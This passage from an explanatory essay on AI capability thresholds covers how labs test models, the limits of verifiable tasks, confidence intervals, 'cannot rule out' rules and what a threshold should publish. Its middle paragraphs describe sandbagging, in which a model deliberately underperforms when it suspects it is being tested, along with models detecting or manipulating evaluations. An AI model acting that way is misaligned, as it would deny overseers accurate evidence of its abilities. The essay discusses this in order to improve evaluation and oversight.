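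Attackers may also get more out of a model than its testers do. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test models with the tools and computing that people are likely to add later. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than it does. It can then use its own records of how much models speed up its work as evidence. This is an advantage because the records cover actual use instead of a stand-in. Nothing similar is possible for biological weapons, so thresholds there need a larger margin between the test result and the level of concern.

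Tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Much of a researcher's work is deciding which experiment is worth running, and nobody has an answer key for that. If a threshold concerns the whole job, a high score on verifiable tasks may overstate how close the model is to reaching it.

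A model might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI includes sandbagging among the areas where it is still developing threat models and tests. Anthropic's policy says that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and the company's August risk report lists the limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

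A model that suspects it is being tested can still do its best, but if it holds back, the result will understate its ability. A model that can do a task 40% of the time, but fails on purpose in half of its tests, will show a success rate of about 20%, below a threshold of 30%. Running more tests makes this figure more precise but no more accurate, because a confidence interval accounts only for luck in the sample of tasks. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying, and the threshold should specify what evidence is acceptable.

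Companies have responded to these doubts partly by shifting the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic had similarly strengthened the protections for a new model in May 2025, before it had determined that they were necessary.

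The difference between "has reached" and "cannot rule out" can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 20%, below the 30% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%, so the company can't rule out a rate above the threshold. If the model succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%, and the model passes. The "cannot rule out" rule gives companies a reason to test more, whereas under a rule that requires proof of danger, a model is more likely to pass if the company runs few tests.

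The weakness of "cannot rule out" is that it may end up applying to every strong model. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying only on those assessments, it chose to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model. That seems right when a test can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, but the decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough rather than whether the model is capable.

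### What a threshold should publish

Each choice in this section can change whether the same model passes, so an outsider can't check a decision without knowing all of them. For the three-route example, a complete statement might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and routes | One named harm and three routes to it, with the reasons for listing them separately |
| Baseline | The same people with the internet and no AI newer than 2023 |
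| Resources | Five people with science degrees, $100,000, six months, ten attempts |
| Measure | The increase in the chance of at least one success |
| Combination | The worst route, with a lower line for more harmful routes |
| Line | An increase of 30 percentage points |
| Uncertainty | The model passes only if the whole 95% interval is below the line |
| Evidence of effort | The checks for underperformance, and their results |
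| Revision | A new search for routes every six months, and after any large jump in general benchmarks |

Each of these entries involves judgement, but stating them lets people dispute a specific one. Someone who thinks $100,000 is too small a budget can say so, and the company can work out whether a larger one would have changed the result.

Anthropic objects to this much detail. In 2024 it stopped committing to particular tests in advance because "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its current policy likewise says that it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Experience supports this objection. A fixed test becomes outdated as models improve, and a company committed to it might have to ignore better evidence.

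But most of the table does not depend on the test, so the company can replace the test items while keeping the harm, the baseline, the resources and the line fixed. The items should often remain secret, since some would help an attacker and any published item may end up in training data. An outside reviewer can inspect them instead. When the test changes, the company can run an older model on the new version and publish both results. If the older model now fails as well, the verdict changed because of the test rather than any new ability.
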